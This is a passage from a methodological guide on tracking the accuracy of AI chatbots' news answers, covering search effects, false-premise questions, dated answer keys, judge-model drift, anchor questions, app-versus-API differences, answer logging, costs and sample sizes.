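Every model did worst in Hindi, and search seems to be the main cause. Without search, GPT-5 did about equally well on the English and Hindi questions, but search raised its score by 31 points in English and only 15 in Hindi. The queries came from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. Part of the gap may also come from the articles, because each language had its own questions. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, which the models found harder in every language.

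Suzgun and colleagues add two cautions about the overall scores. First, BBC stories are prominent and easy to find on the web, so scores would probably be lower for less well-known outlets. (The BBC's restrictions on crawlers make its stories harder to find for companies that obey them.) Second, Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the questions and came first. Its lead over Grok 4 was about 13 questions out of 2,100, and the team warns against relying on gaps that small. A tracker can avoid any advantage to the question writer by using a model it doesn't test to write the questions.

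### How much of it was news?

The team repeated the English questions with search switched off. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points, and Grok 4 went from 0.8 errors a day to 12.2 out of 25. Yet the models still chose the right option 51–61% of the time, when blind guessing would give 20%. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest:

k + (1 − k)/5 = 0.51 to 0.61, so k = 0.39 to 0.51

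On that assumption, the models could answer between two-fifths and half of the questions without that day's news. Some published examples suggest why. One is about which Indian government department houses the country's foreign intelligence service, and another is about the average audience of *Dawson's Creek*, a television drama that ended in 2003. Both details appeared in that day's articles, but only as background. Anyone tracking news answers should write questions about what the article reports as new. They should also try every question on a model without search and report separately on those it gets right.

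With search on, the two kinds of retrieval failure described earlier made up 71.5% of the errors, while misreading the right page accounted for 3.3%. These shares are approximate because the three language models that sorted the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of them. In 141 cases all three disagreed, and a fixed order of priority decided the category.

### Taking the options away

People who ask an assistant about the news don't supply five possible answers, so on 6 April 2026 the team put one day's questions to the models both with and without options. Three judge models marked the open answers. Over 850 pairs, accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the judge.

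One of the February answers shows how multiple-choice options can help a model. Asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, GPT-5 combined a licence count for 2023 with a population figure for 2019 and got about 6,050 per 100,000 people. It then chose the nearest option, 6,240, which was the figure in the article. Without the options, it would presumably have given its own estimate.

Part of the drop may be due to how the judges marked failed searches. They counted "I could not find" as a wrong answer, so models that admitted a failed search lost marks in the open format but could still guess correctly in the multiple-choice format. The published totals do not separate these admissions from false statements.

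The figures on Suzgun and colleagues' web page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, contradict their statement that the models ranked identically in both formats. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came second with answer options, at 93.3%, and fourth without them, at 75.3–76.7%, behind Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The margins are only a few questions out of 150, so neither ranking is reliable. Gemini 3 Pro came first, but its results are not comparable with the others because they cover only 100 questions and leave out Hindi and French.

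Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark in many languages and work well for spotting large differences between models. But a tracker meant to describe what users read has to use open questions, which take more work to mark.

### Questions that contain a mistake

Users also misremember the news, so their questions can contain a *false premise*, or wrong assumption. To test the effect of false premises, the team altered one fact in each of a set of English-language news questions from four days. In one, the team asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., who had supposedly died at 84. His father, the civil-rights leader, was the one who had died. These questions had a sixth answer option, such as "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer".

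| Model (February 2026) | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Accuracy, false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 scored barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing. Claude noticed far more false premises than Grok but got fewer questions right. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that noticing a mistake and recovering from it are partly separate abilities.

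The multiple-choice format may account for some of that gap. In the Jackson question, the intended answer was "None of the above", but the options included "Jesse Louis Burns", the father's real birth name. A model that correctly took the question to be about the father and chose that name would have been marked wrong, although a person might have found "You probably mean his father, who was born Jesse Louis Burns" the most useful reply. With open answers, a marker can record whether the assistant pointed out the mistake and whether it then gave the right facts.

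The test used 100 questions per model, all in English and all designed to mislead, so the scores do not measure how often ordinary users receive a false answer. To track this weakness over time, researchers should ask each altered question alongside its true version. The difference between the two scores shows the effect of the false premise even if one month's news is harder than another's.

### An answer key with dates

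Suzgun and colleagues took each right answer from one BBC article. They checked the questions by hand and corrected four faulty entries in the answer key, but harder cases remained. BBC Arabic reported that Morocco had evacuated about 180,000 people from the flooded city of Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 found headlines that put the number at 50,000, probably an earlier count. That figure was not among the options, so the model chose 10,000. The BBC also reported that 125 million people watched Bad Bunny's Super Bowl half-time show. Gemini 3 Pro found that figure given for the game itself and two higher figures for the show. It chose 135 million and was marked wrong.

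In the Moroccan case, the model had probably found an old figure, and in the Super Bowl case the key itself may have been wrong. Marking against a single article treats both as plain errors. A better key for each question would contain:

- the exact wording, and the date and hour when the assistant received it;
- the accepted answer, with a range for numbers that sources round or estimate;
- at least two independent reports that support it, with saved copies and publication times;
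- earlier answers that used to be right, and when each went out of date;
- later corrections, each on a new line with its own date.

Researchers should never overwrite the original entry. If officials revise the Moroccan figure in March, an answer from February that gave 180,000 was still right on the evidence then available. A second mark can record whether the answer agrees with later evidence. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a framework for detecting risks in AI systems, applies the same principle to professional guidelines by labeling each scored exchange with the version of the policy and evidence in force at the time.

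The question also has to specify which fact it is asking for. "How many people watched the half-time show?" has several defensible answers, so it is better to ask how many viewers Nielsen counted, which has only one. If reliable reports still conflict when the assistant replies, the answer key should list each figure, and an answer that presents one of them as settled should lose marks for overconfidence.

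### Four marks for each answer

A single right-or-wrong mark combines faults that have different causes. In the February test, 9.2% of the errors were failures of format. In one of them, GPT-5 entered the letter of a wrong option and then correctly wrote that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat. A user would have learned the right fact. Separate marks keep such cases apart:

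| Mark | Possible values | What the marker checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right, partly right, out of date, wrong | The answer against the dated key |
| Sourcing | Supported, unsupported, no source | Whether the cited page contains the claim |
| Expressed uncertainty | Suitable, too confident, too hesitant | The wording against the state of the evidence |
| Non-response | Answered, partly answered, declined or avoided | Whether the user got an answer at all |

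To judge sourcing, the marker has to open the linked page, since a link alone proves little. In February, GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers but came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links in 84.7% and came third. Published trackers classify answers in different ways. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, checks whether a chatbot repeats a false claim, while the European public broadcasters mark accuracy and sourcing, among other qualities.

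Unanswered questions need their own mark because including or excluding them can reverse a trend. Suppose an assistant answers 95 of 100 questions in May and gets 86 right. In June it answers only 70 of 100 and gets 66 right. Its accuracy over all questions falls from 86% to 66%, but its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 91% to 94%. Reporting either figure alone would mislead readers.

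### Marking by people

At least two people should independently mark a sample of the answers without knowing which assistant wrote each one or when. An answer can reveal which assistant wrote it even after the product's name is removed. In the February test, the Gemini models' citations included Google redirect addresses that no other model used, and one of Claude's answers opened by announcing its searches. The organizers can replace links with saved copies of the pages and cut such openings. They should also mix answers from earlier rounds into each batch. If the markers have become stricter since the spring, they will then give the spring answers lower marks too, and the organizers will not mistake stricter marking for a decline in the assistant.

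Raw agreement between two markers can look better than it is. If each marks 90% of answers right, they will agree on 82% of them by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 94% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, κ is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The markers should discuss the answers they marked differently, and a third person should settle any they still disagree on. Frequent disagreement about one question usually means its wording or its answer key is unclear.

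### Checking a judge model

Few teams can pay people to mark thousands of answers a week, so a judge model does most of the marking. In the April test, all three judges agreed on 94.7% of answers, with a kappa of 0.915 on a three-marker version of the measure. But models can make the same mistake, and Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among their judges does not replace checking the marks against people's.

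News is particularly risky to mark with a judge model if the model relies on its training instead of the answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing right answers in the key with wrong ones and telling 13 judge models to mark strictly by the new key. On FreshQA, a set of questions that includes fast-changing facts, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 97.1% to 64.3% when the replacement was a random name or thing of the same type, and from 98.0% to 89.6% when it was a plausible answer. The judges often rejected answers that matched the key because the key conflicted with what they had learned in training, and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

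A real news event can create the same conflict. If a country changed its prime minister yesterday, a judge that learned the old name may mark the right answer wrong. Most news resembles the plausible replacements more than the random ones, so the smaller drop is probably the better guide. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any comparison. But these errors would cluster in questions about facts that have just changed, which matter most to a news tracker. Researchers can test a judge beforehand by giving it pairs of answers to such questions, one with the new fact and one with the old.

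The check against people should also compare strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the strictest and most lenient models' average marks were 219 points apart. In a second set of essays, each marked by two trained people, the two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale and the models' by 15–33%. A check on news answers should therefore compare the share the judge accepts with the share people accept, as well as count how often they agree.

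Calibration on 100 human-marked essays removed most of the difference in strictness, but judges still disagreed with people about individual essays. Marking the same essay repeatedly made the scores steadier but not more accurate. Sunkavalli also found that a judge's marks influenced one another when it gave them all in one reply. Asking for each mark in a separate request roughly halved this effect, so a news tracker should request the marks for accuracy, sourcing and uncertainty one at a time.

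### When the judge changes

A judge model can change between versions, just like the assistants it marks. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the two models in each pair differed in strictness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor. A tracker that changed judges between rounds could therefore report a sharp decline or improvement in assistants that had not changed.

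Pinning the judge's version only delays the problem. One of Sunkavalli's judges, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study. Papers can also be unclear about which models they used. Suzgun and colleagues name GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 among the models that sorted the errors in one place, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in another.

A change in the judge can be detected by keeping a set of old answers with human marks and having the current judge mark them again. The answers never change, so a shift in their average mark beyond the usual noise must come from the judge or its instructions. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) builds a monitoring system this way and shows how much re-marking it needs. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, average scores moved by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 stored items and one re-marking for every 20 new items, the system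 detected the change in 4 of 60 simulated runs. With 200 stored items and one re-marking for every five new items, it detected the change in all 60 runs, and in 50 of 60 on a second dataset.

Larger shifts are easier to detect. In Sunkavalli's study, re-marking 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest, a 19-point change, took about 100 essays. A right-or-wrong mark carries less information than a score out of 1,000, so a news tracker should store a few hundred answers, including difficult ones and some from every assistant.

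Suppose an assistant's accuracy drops from 80% in one month to 74% in the next, and the tracker changed judges in between. The old judge accepted 160 of 200 stored answers. The new judge, marking the same answers, rejects 12 of those 160 and accepts two of the other 40, for a total of 150, or 75%. The change of judge therefore probably accounts for about five points of the six-point drop. People can read the 14 disputed answers to see which judge is more often right.

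Subtracting five points from every later score would be a poor solution, though, because the gap between the two judges' scores may vary with the kind of answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three judge models on research proposals. The new Gemma gave lower scores than the old one to weak proposals and higher scores to strong ones, so no single correction can fix the difference. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, even though its comments still fitted each proposal. Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting the scores if only the general level has moved, re-marking everything if the order has changed, and not using the new judge if it no longer distinguishes good work from bad. A news tracker that has kept the full text of its answers can usually re-mark them all with the new judge, and should publish the old and new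 series together.

### Harder questions or worse answers?

GPT-5 answered 85.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in February and 81.3% on 6 April. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 90.4% to 93.3%. The April figures cover only one day, and both models' daily scores varied by about that much in February, so chance could explain the differences. Even a full month of April scores would not show for certain whether the models' ability had changed, because the questions were different from February's. As *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains, the same score on two different sets of questions can reflect two different levels of ability.

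School examiners solve this problem with *anchor questions*, which they repeat in every round alongside the new ones. A simple way to use them is the Rasch model, which Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) applies to language models. It assumes that the chance *p* of a right answer depends only on the difference between the assistant's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, *b*:

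ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of a right answer. It is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.94 at 95%.

A tracker could ask the same 200 anchor questions in March and April, plus 200 fresh ones each month. If we assume for simplicity that all the questions in a set are equally hard, and set the difficulty of the anchors at 0, then the assistant's ability is the log-odds of its anchor score. The difficulty of the fresh questions is that ability minus the log-odds of the fresh score.

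| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor questions right | 80% | 75% |
| Fresh questions right | 84% | 70% |
| Ability, θ | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| Difficulty of fresh questions, *b* | 1.39 − 1.66 = −0.27 | 1.10 − 0.85 = 0.25 |

The score on fresh questions fell by 14 points. Combining April's ability with March's difficulty shows how much of this reflects a worse assistant: 1.10 + 0.27 = 1.37, which corresponds to 80%. So the assistant's decline explains about four of the lost points, from 84% to 80%, and harder questions explain the other ten. Unlike a correction that adds a fixed number of percentage points, this method can never produce a score above 100%. But it depends heavily on the anchors. The five-point drop used in this example is only ten answers, some of which could have changed by chance.

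Anchors that every assistant gets right, or every assistant gets wrong, don't help distinguish between assistants. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) therefore keeps only questions that are informative about a panel of reference models. Such a selection can quickly become outdated. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, selected questions on which the models available on 24 August 2026 scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, only 29 of the 108 models on its public board were in that range, and the best scored 91.6%. Researchers can replace anchors that are no longer informative after using the old and new ones together for a time, as in a fixed panel. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, uses this principle to add whole test sets, estimating the difficulty of the new questions while holding the old values fixed.

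The method assumes that an anchor stays equally hard, but a question about news can become easier with time, a problem examiners do not have. Two months after a rocket leak is reported, more pages cover it than on the day, and eventually a new model's training data will include it. If the anchors become easier, an unchanged assistant will appear to improve, and the calculation will make the fresh questions look harder than they are. Anchors on settled events can track how well an assistant finds and reads established facts, but they cannot fully replace questions about same-day news.

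Rounds can also be linked by having the same models answer every set of questions, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) does to put separate sets on one scale. A news tracker could give a fixed version of one model each new question along with the article that contains the answer. If the model's score drops, the questions have probably become harder to understand. This would not show whether the article had become harder to find, which matters more because so many errors come from retrieval.

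The safest comparison is between assistants that receive the same questions in the same hour. If the scores of six assistants all drop ten points in a month, harder questions are a likely cause, though a change in the information available on the web could have the same effect. If only one score drops that much and the others hold steady, harder questions are a much less likely explanation, and the researchers should look for a change in that assistant.

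## Collecting and storing the answers

Researchers can question an assistant through the consumer app, on the web or a phone, or have a program send questions to the provider's API. The API is faster and easier to control. A program can usually pin a model version, set the temperature, and receive the answer along with the model's name, the token count and the reason the answer ended. The app shows much less about how it produced an answer, but its answers are the ones most people read.

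### How far the app and the API differ

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared API and app answers from seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between 6 March and 24 May 2026. They sent the same prompts from nine standard tests to both within seconds of each other, and repeated each prompt five times. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. On the test of open factual questions, the closest of the nine to news, the API scored 49.9% and the apps 46.0%. The gap varied widely. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the app on one test of everyday reasoning, while GPT-5.3 Instant scored 2.5 points higher in the app on a test of social bias.

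The team then tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts made the API answers about as inconsistent as the apps' answers, but the average absolute difference in accuracy between app and API barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature made no reliable difference either. Providers do not disclose exactly which model an app runs, so some of the gap may be due to a difference between models.

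Wang and colleagues switched search off, or told Gemini not to use it, so their results leave out the part of the product that matters most for news. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant through ChatGPT's website and the API, with and without search. With search on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the website's and the API's answers. Chance probably explains part of this, because an assistant may cite different pages each time it answers. Many answers also cited no pages. On a set of safety questions, the API was 2.6 points more accurate than the website without search, but 3.8 points less accurate with it.

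How much an assistant's sources differ between its app and its API seems to depend on the provider. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found nearly the same mix of source types in Perplexity's app and API. Government and public bodies accounted for 26.4% of ChatGPT's English citations, but 70.6% of those from GPT-5.4 mini through the API. ChatGPT may have been running a larger model, which could account for some of the difference.

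The gap between app and API can change over time, so a tracker that uses only the API can miss trends in the app. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports how strongly models endorsed a pseudoscientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In a later round, the API answers still scored a steady 75, but the web scores had fallen sharply, many of them to zero. Newer models also differ between the two routes. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which covers GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna among others, models showed less hostility on psychological questionnaires through the API than in the app.

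Some trackers try to imitate the app by combining its components. Dai and colleagues added an emulated ChatGPT to the AI Watchman website. The emulation counts an article as refused if either the GPT model or OpenAI's separate moderation filter rejects it. It leaves out ChatGPT's own system prompt, and outsiders cannot confirm that ChatGPT combines the model and the filter in this way. The emulation also switches from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025, so a sudden change in refusals at that point could come from the switch.

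A tracker meant to describe what the public reads should collect its main series from the app. The API is better suited to control questions and large numbers of repeats. Sending perhaps 50 questions through both in every round would show whether the gap between their answers is changing.

### Keeping the conditions constant

An app's answer can depend on who asks, from where and on which device. A tracker needs to keep these conditions fixed for its main series, and can vary them in a smaller comparison.

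| Condition | Main series | When to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Several new accounts with the same settings, used in rotation | To check whether accounts receive different versions |
| Subscription | The tier that most of the intended audience uses | To compare free and paying users |
| Location | One city and one network | For local news, or to compare countries |
| Language | The same for the account, browser and question | To compare what speakers of different languages are told |
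| Device | One, such as the desktop website | To find out what phone users see |
| History and memory | Off, with a new chat for every question | To study personalization, using a scripted history |

In 2024, Cen and colleagues decided against testing chatbots partly because they would have needed new accounts every day to remove the influence of past chats. Later studies used simpler methods. Wang and colleagues turned off memory and chat history, created a new browser profile for each run and opened a new conversation before every question. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, used ChatGPT's temporary chats. Encarnación and colleagues did not log in, which limits the test to the model that logged-out visitors get.

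Accounts with identical settings may receive different versions of an assistant, because providers sometimes try out a change on some users first. Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same 200 questions three times from each of three accounts. The accounts scored 93.9%, 93.8% and 90.7%. The difference could be due to chance, but a tracker that switched from the first account to the third between rounds would have recorded a three-point decline. Using all the accounts in every round avoids this problem.

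Location also needs to be controlled because it can affect the results. For their comparison with ordinary Google results, Cen and colleagues picked one of five US states at random for each question each day. This prevented any one state from dominating the results, but it also meant that a question's results could change overnight because the first search came from Oklahoma and the second from New Jersey. Asking from the same set of places in every round keeps the variety without adding false changes. Proxies, which are servers that forward requests from another address, can cause a similar problem if they are in different cities.

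Switching devices can change an assistant's answers as much as a new model does. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) compares the web and phone versions of four Chinese assistants. DeepSeek's answers averaged 1,792 characters on the web and 1,157 on the phone, while Qwen cited an average of 20.1 sources per answer on the web and 11.0 on the phone.

The way software enters a question can alter the test. Wang and colleagues found that one website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so they had their software type the text into the box instead. Before each round, somebody should look at a few conversations on screen to check that the assistant received the question as intended.

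### What to record for each answer

Later researchers may ask questions that the original team never considered, so the record should let them reconstruct as much as possible. The example below uses the Arizona election question.

| What to keep | Example or detail | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Question number and exact prompt | AZ-014, "Who is running for governor of Arizona?" | Whether the wording changed |
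| Times sent and completed, in UTC | 14 October 2026, 15:02:11 and 15:02:39 | Whether the answer came before or after an event |
| Product, route, and model name requested and returned | ChatGPT, website, and the name shown on screen | Whether an announced update explains a change |
| Settings and conditions | Temperature and length limit for the API; account, tier, city, language, device and memory for the app | Whether the test itself changed |
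| Search | Whether it ran, and the queries if shown | Whether the assistant looked for current information |
| Links | Separate lists for the text, any side panel and any other search results | Which sources the reader could see |
| Cited pages | A saved copy of each, with the time | Whether the page supported the answer |
| Answer | Full text, the raw API response or web page, and a screenshot | What the user read, and how it looked |
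| Outcome | Complete, cut off, refused or failed, with any error code and the attempt number | Why an answer is missing or incomplete |

Recording times in UTC, the world's reference time, prevents confusion over dates. A question sent from Phoenix at 11:30 p.m. on 3 November is recorded as 06:30 UTC on 4 November, which could be before or after an election result. The completion time also matters if a search takes several minutes.

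Recording only the model's name is not enough, because a provider can change the safety filters or request routing behind a pinned version, as Żatuchin points out in *The Dice Roll Method* (2026).

The links need separate lists because products reveal different parts of a search. For example, ChatGPT's website had a panel of extra sources that Encarnación and colleagues did not get from the API. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, the sources cited in an answer are not a complete record of what the search returned. If a tracker records only the cited links, researchers cannot tell whether the search missed a page or the model did not use it.

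The software should save cited pages as soon as the answer arrives, since a news site may rewrite a story within minutes. It can also send the address to a public web archive, but some sites block archiving, so the software needs to keep its own copy. Many answers will cite the same page, so the software can save space by storing each version only once. To detect duplicates, it can compute a *hash* of each file, a short code that in practice is the same only for identical files. If copyright prevents the team from publishing full pages, the team can publish the addresses, times and hashes instead.

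The raw files matter because the software that extracts the answer can make errors. Wang and colleagues saved every complete web page and extracted the text later, so they could fix extraction errors without asking the question again. A screenshot preserves details that the file may no longer show years later, such as the position of a warning or whether the sources were hidden behind a button.

These originals should be kept in read-only storage, well away from any test data, so that mistakes in the analysis are less likely and easier to fix. Żatuchin, who studies how often models recommend brands and whose company sells a product based on the method, had to correct the first version of *The Dice Roll Method*. A later step in the analysis had replaced the real study files with artificial test data, and another measure had counted the word "Research" in each answer. Because the original answers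 were still available, Żatuchin could recompute the results, and withdrew the paper's fixed recommendations on the number of repeats.

### How missing answers create false trends

Some answers always go missing during collection, and they are rarely a random selection. Suppose an assistant normally gets 90% of 80 routine questions right and 50% of 20 questions about breaking news, for an overall score of 82%. One day, its search tool is overloaded and 15 of the breaking-news questions time out. If the tracker drops them, the expected score on the remaining 85 questions is 87.6%, so the outage looks like an improvement of more than five points.

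The tracker should publish the number of missing answers beside the score. It can also show the range of scores those answers could have produced. If all 15 missing answers had been wrong, the score would have been 74.5%, and if all had been right, it would have been 89.5%. A change within that range might be due to the missing answers alone.

Some errors that look like technical faults are refusals. In AI Watchman's tests, GPT-5 sometimes returned an "Invalid prompt" error with a message that OpenAI had limited access to the content for safety reasons. DeepSeek returned the error "Content Exists Risk", especially when the prompt was in Chinese. Discarding every error as a technical fault would leave these refusals out of the data, and the refusal rate would seem to fall if a provider switched from written refusals to error codes.

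Retries can have an even larger effect. Suppose a model refuses a question 30% of the time, independently on each attempt. If the software asks once, it records a refusal rate of 30%. If it asks up to three times and keeps the first real answer, it records a refusal only when all three attempts fail, which happens 2.7% of the time. Changing the retry rule halfway through a study would look like a major change in policy. This is a realistic danger because refusals are often inconsistent. In the study by Encarnación and colleagues, ChatGPT refused four questions at least once, three of them in only one of three runs.

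AI Watchman changed its retry rule in mid-August 2025 and began resubmitting shortened articles. Most of GPT-4.1's refusals had cited length, so comparisons across that date must account for the change.

Wang and colleagues handled failures more cautiously. Their software refreshed the page if no answer appeared within 90 seconds, and asked again in a new conversation if the answer was still unfinished after 600 seconds. It kept refusals as answers and did not retry them. A tracker can use similar rules, with three additions:

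- Save every attempt, including the failed ones, and use the first completed answer or refusal for the main figures.
- Stop retrying after a fixed time, such as an hour, because a later answer may draw on newer reports.
- Write out the full list of expected answers before each round, so that the software can report what is missing.

Researchers should keep answers that break off early in the record and give them their own label. Such answers distorted some results of the 2024 election study. If the number of empty answers suddenly rises, researchers should check the saved pages, since a redesigned website can prevent the software from finding the text.

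### What a tracker costs

Cen and colleagues published an itemized bill for their 2024 election study.

| Supplier | What it provided | Paid | Donated credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 532 million tokens | $7,222 | $10,000 |
| Anthropic | 2.2 billion tokens | $13,779 | None |
| Google | Gemini answers | $2,222 | $1,300 |
| Perplexity | Answers with built-in search | $4,635 | None |
| Serper | 4.2 million searches for the search-enabled models | $4,125 | None |
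| ValueSERP | 1.2 million Google searches for comparison | $1,499 | None |
| Total | | $33,482 | $11,300 |

The full cost was therefore about $44,800, even with the tight limit on answer length and not counting the researchers' time.

The cost of one answer through an API is roughly:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + (searches × price per search)

Cen and colleagues paid Anthropic an average of about $3 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. At those rates, an answer with search that used 10,000 input tokens, mostly text from web pages, and 500 output tokens would cost 3 cents for input and 0.7 cents for output. If the answer took one search, priced at a cent, the total would be 4.7 cents. These are sample prices, and a budget for a tracker would need the providers' current rates.

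| Schedule for 200 questions and four assistants | Answers per year | Cost per year at 4.7 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly, five repeats | 208,000 | $9,800 |
| Weekly, 20 repeats | 832,000 | $39,100 |
| Daily, five repeats | 1,460,000 | $68,600 |

The 20-repeat schedule is in the range that Metaxa and Engler suggest. Marking adds about 2 cents per answer, or $4,200 a year on the cheapest schedule, if a judge model makes three separate checks of each answer and each check uses 2,000 input and 50 output tokens at the same prices. Checking the cited pages in full would cost more.

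Search shifts most of the cost from output to input. Output accounted for two-thirds of what Cen and colleagues paid Anthropic, but input accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost in this example. Shorter answers would save little, while doubling the number of pages the product reads would raise the price from 4.7 to 7.7 cents.

AI Watchman saves money by sending its OpenAI questions in batches and running DeepSeek during cheaper hours. This works for its ten-day rounds of questions about fixed encyclopedia articles, but it would make answers about yesterday's events almost impossible to compare.

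When collecting answers from the app, time is a bigger limit than the subscription price. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions in three hours. At that pace, asking one assistant 200 questions five times each takes 20 hours. The election study's roughly 10,000 daily prompts would take more than eight days per assistant, so a daily tracker of the app has to use a much smaller set of questions. Someone also has to repair the software when a website changes. Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access. They also want foundations and universities to build shared systems, so that each team doesn't have to pay for the same answers.

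### Terms of service and the law

Collecting answers from an app may break the provider's rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that terms of service can restrict automated browsing even for research, which may prevent others from repeating their study. They waited two hours whenever they reached a usage limit, and published their software with advice on following the applicable terms and laws. Encarnación and colleagues spaced out their requests but also used rotating proxies, which a provider might see as a way around its limits.

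APIs carry less risk because providers build them for automated use, but their terms can still restrict what customers do with the results. Before starting, a team should save a dated copy of each provider's terms and get legal advice on test accounts, automated browsing, proxies and the storage of news articles. It should check the terms again during the project because they can change.

Metaxa and Engler warn that some AI companies may take legal action to discourage independent research, as some social media companies have done. They propose a *safe harbor* law to protect researchers who audit or monitor language models or study their users. They also want universities to be ready to defend such work. A small newsroom or an independent researcher may have no institution to defend them, so the risk of a lawsuit could deter them even if they would probably win.

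The European Union's Digital Services Act was not written with assistants in mind, but it lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to elections. The European Commission designates these services, generally because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search has been on the list since 2023, so there is a good argument that researchers can request data about its AI Overviews. A standalone assistant is covered only if the Commission classes it as a platform or search engine and designates it, so researchers need to check the current list for each product. The Act also gives researchers a separate right to publicly accessible data, but this is unlikely to help much with assistants because most of their answers appear in private chats.

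Researchers would still need to collect answers independently even if a provider gave them data. Wang and colleagues cite audits of social media platforms suggesting that the data that companies give researchers may not match what users see. A team that obtains a provider's logs should therefore compare them with its own saved answers from the same dates.

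## Telling a real change from random variation

The percentages a tracker produces go up and down even when neither the assistant nor the news has changed. Suppose an assistant answers a question falsely 30% of the time. A tracker that asks it once in May and once in June will get one true answer and one false answer in 42% of cases (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). With 200 such questions, about 84 would appear to have improved or declined. Most of these changes would cancel out in the total, but anyone reading the results question by question would see all of them.

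### What 20 repeats can show

In AI Watchman's follow-up tests, GPT-4.1 refused one article on abortion in 75 of 100 attempts. The system usually makes only one attempt, so it would have recorded compliance a quarter of the time. Dai and colleagues suggest that such articles lie near the boundary of what the model treats as forbidden, where its behaviour is least consistent.

The advice to repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times agrees with a simulation by Żatuchin, which compared two sets of answers to one question from one model. With five answers in each set, a standard rank test detected a "large" difference only 15–19% of the time. Raising the detection rate to 80% took 15 to 25 answers per set. Medium differences needed 30 or more, and small ones more than 40.

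The simulation counted a difference between two sets of answers as large if *Cliff's delta* was at least 0.474. Cliff's delta is the chance that an answer from one set scores higher than an answer from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. If answers are scored only as right or false, it equals the difference between the two rates of false answers, so a rise from 10% to about 57% would just count as large. Twenty repeats can therefore detect a change that big, but they give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the true rate is 30%, usually between two and ten of the 20 answers will be false.

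The simulation also concerned counts of brand names, and Żatuchin now recommends a pilot study instead of a fixed number of repeats. To distinguish questions from one another with a reliability of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is:

repeats = 4 × (variance among answers to the same question) / (variance between questions)

With 250 different questions put to three models, one or two repeats were enough. With five versions of one question about gifts, the estimate was 56 repeats, and the data were compatible with almost any larger number. This rule helps identify which questions are hard for an assistant, but detecting a change over time is a separate problem.

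### How many answers a comparison needs

To find out whether the overall rate of false answers has risen, researchers have to choose two risks. The *significance level* is the chance of reporting a change when there is none, usually 5%. *Power* is the chance of detecting a change of a given size, usually 80%. For rates *p₁* and *p₂* in two periods, the number of independent answers needed in each is approximately:

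n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 10% to 20%:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

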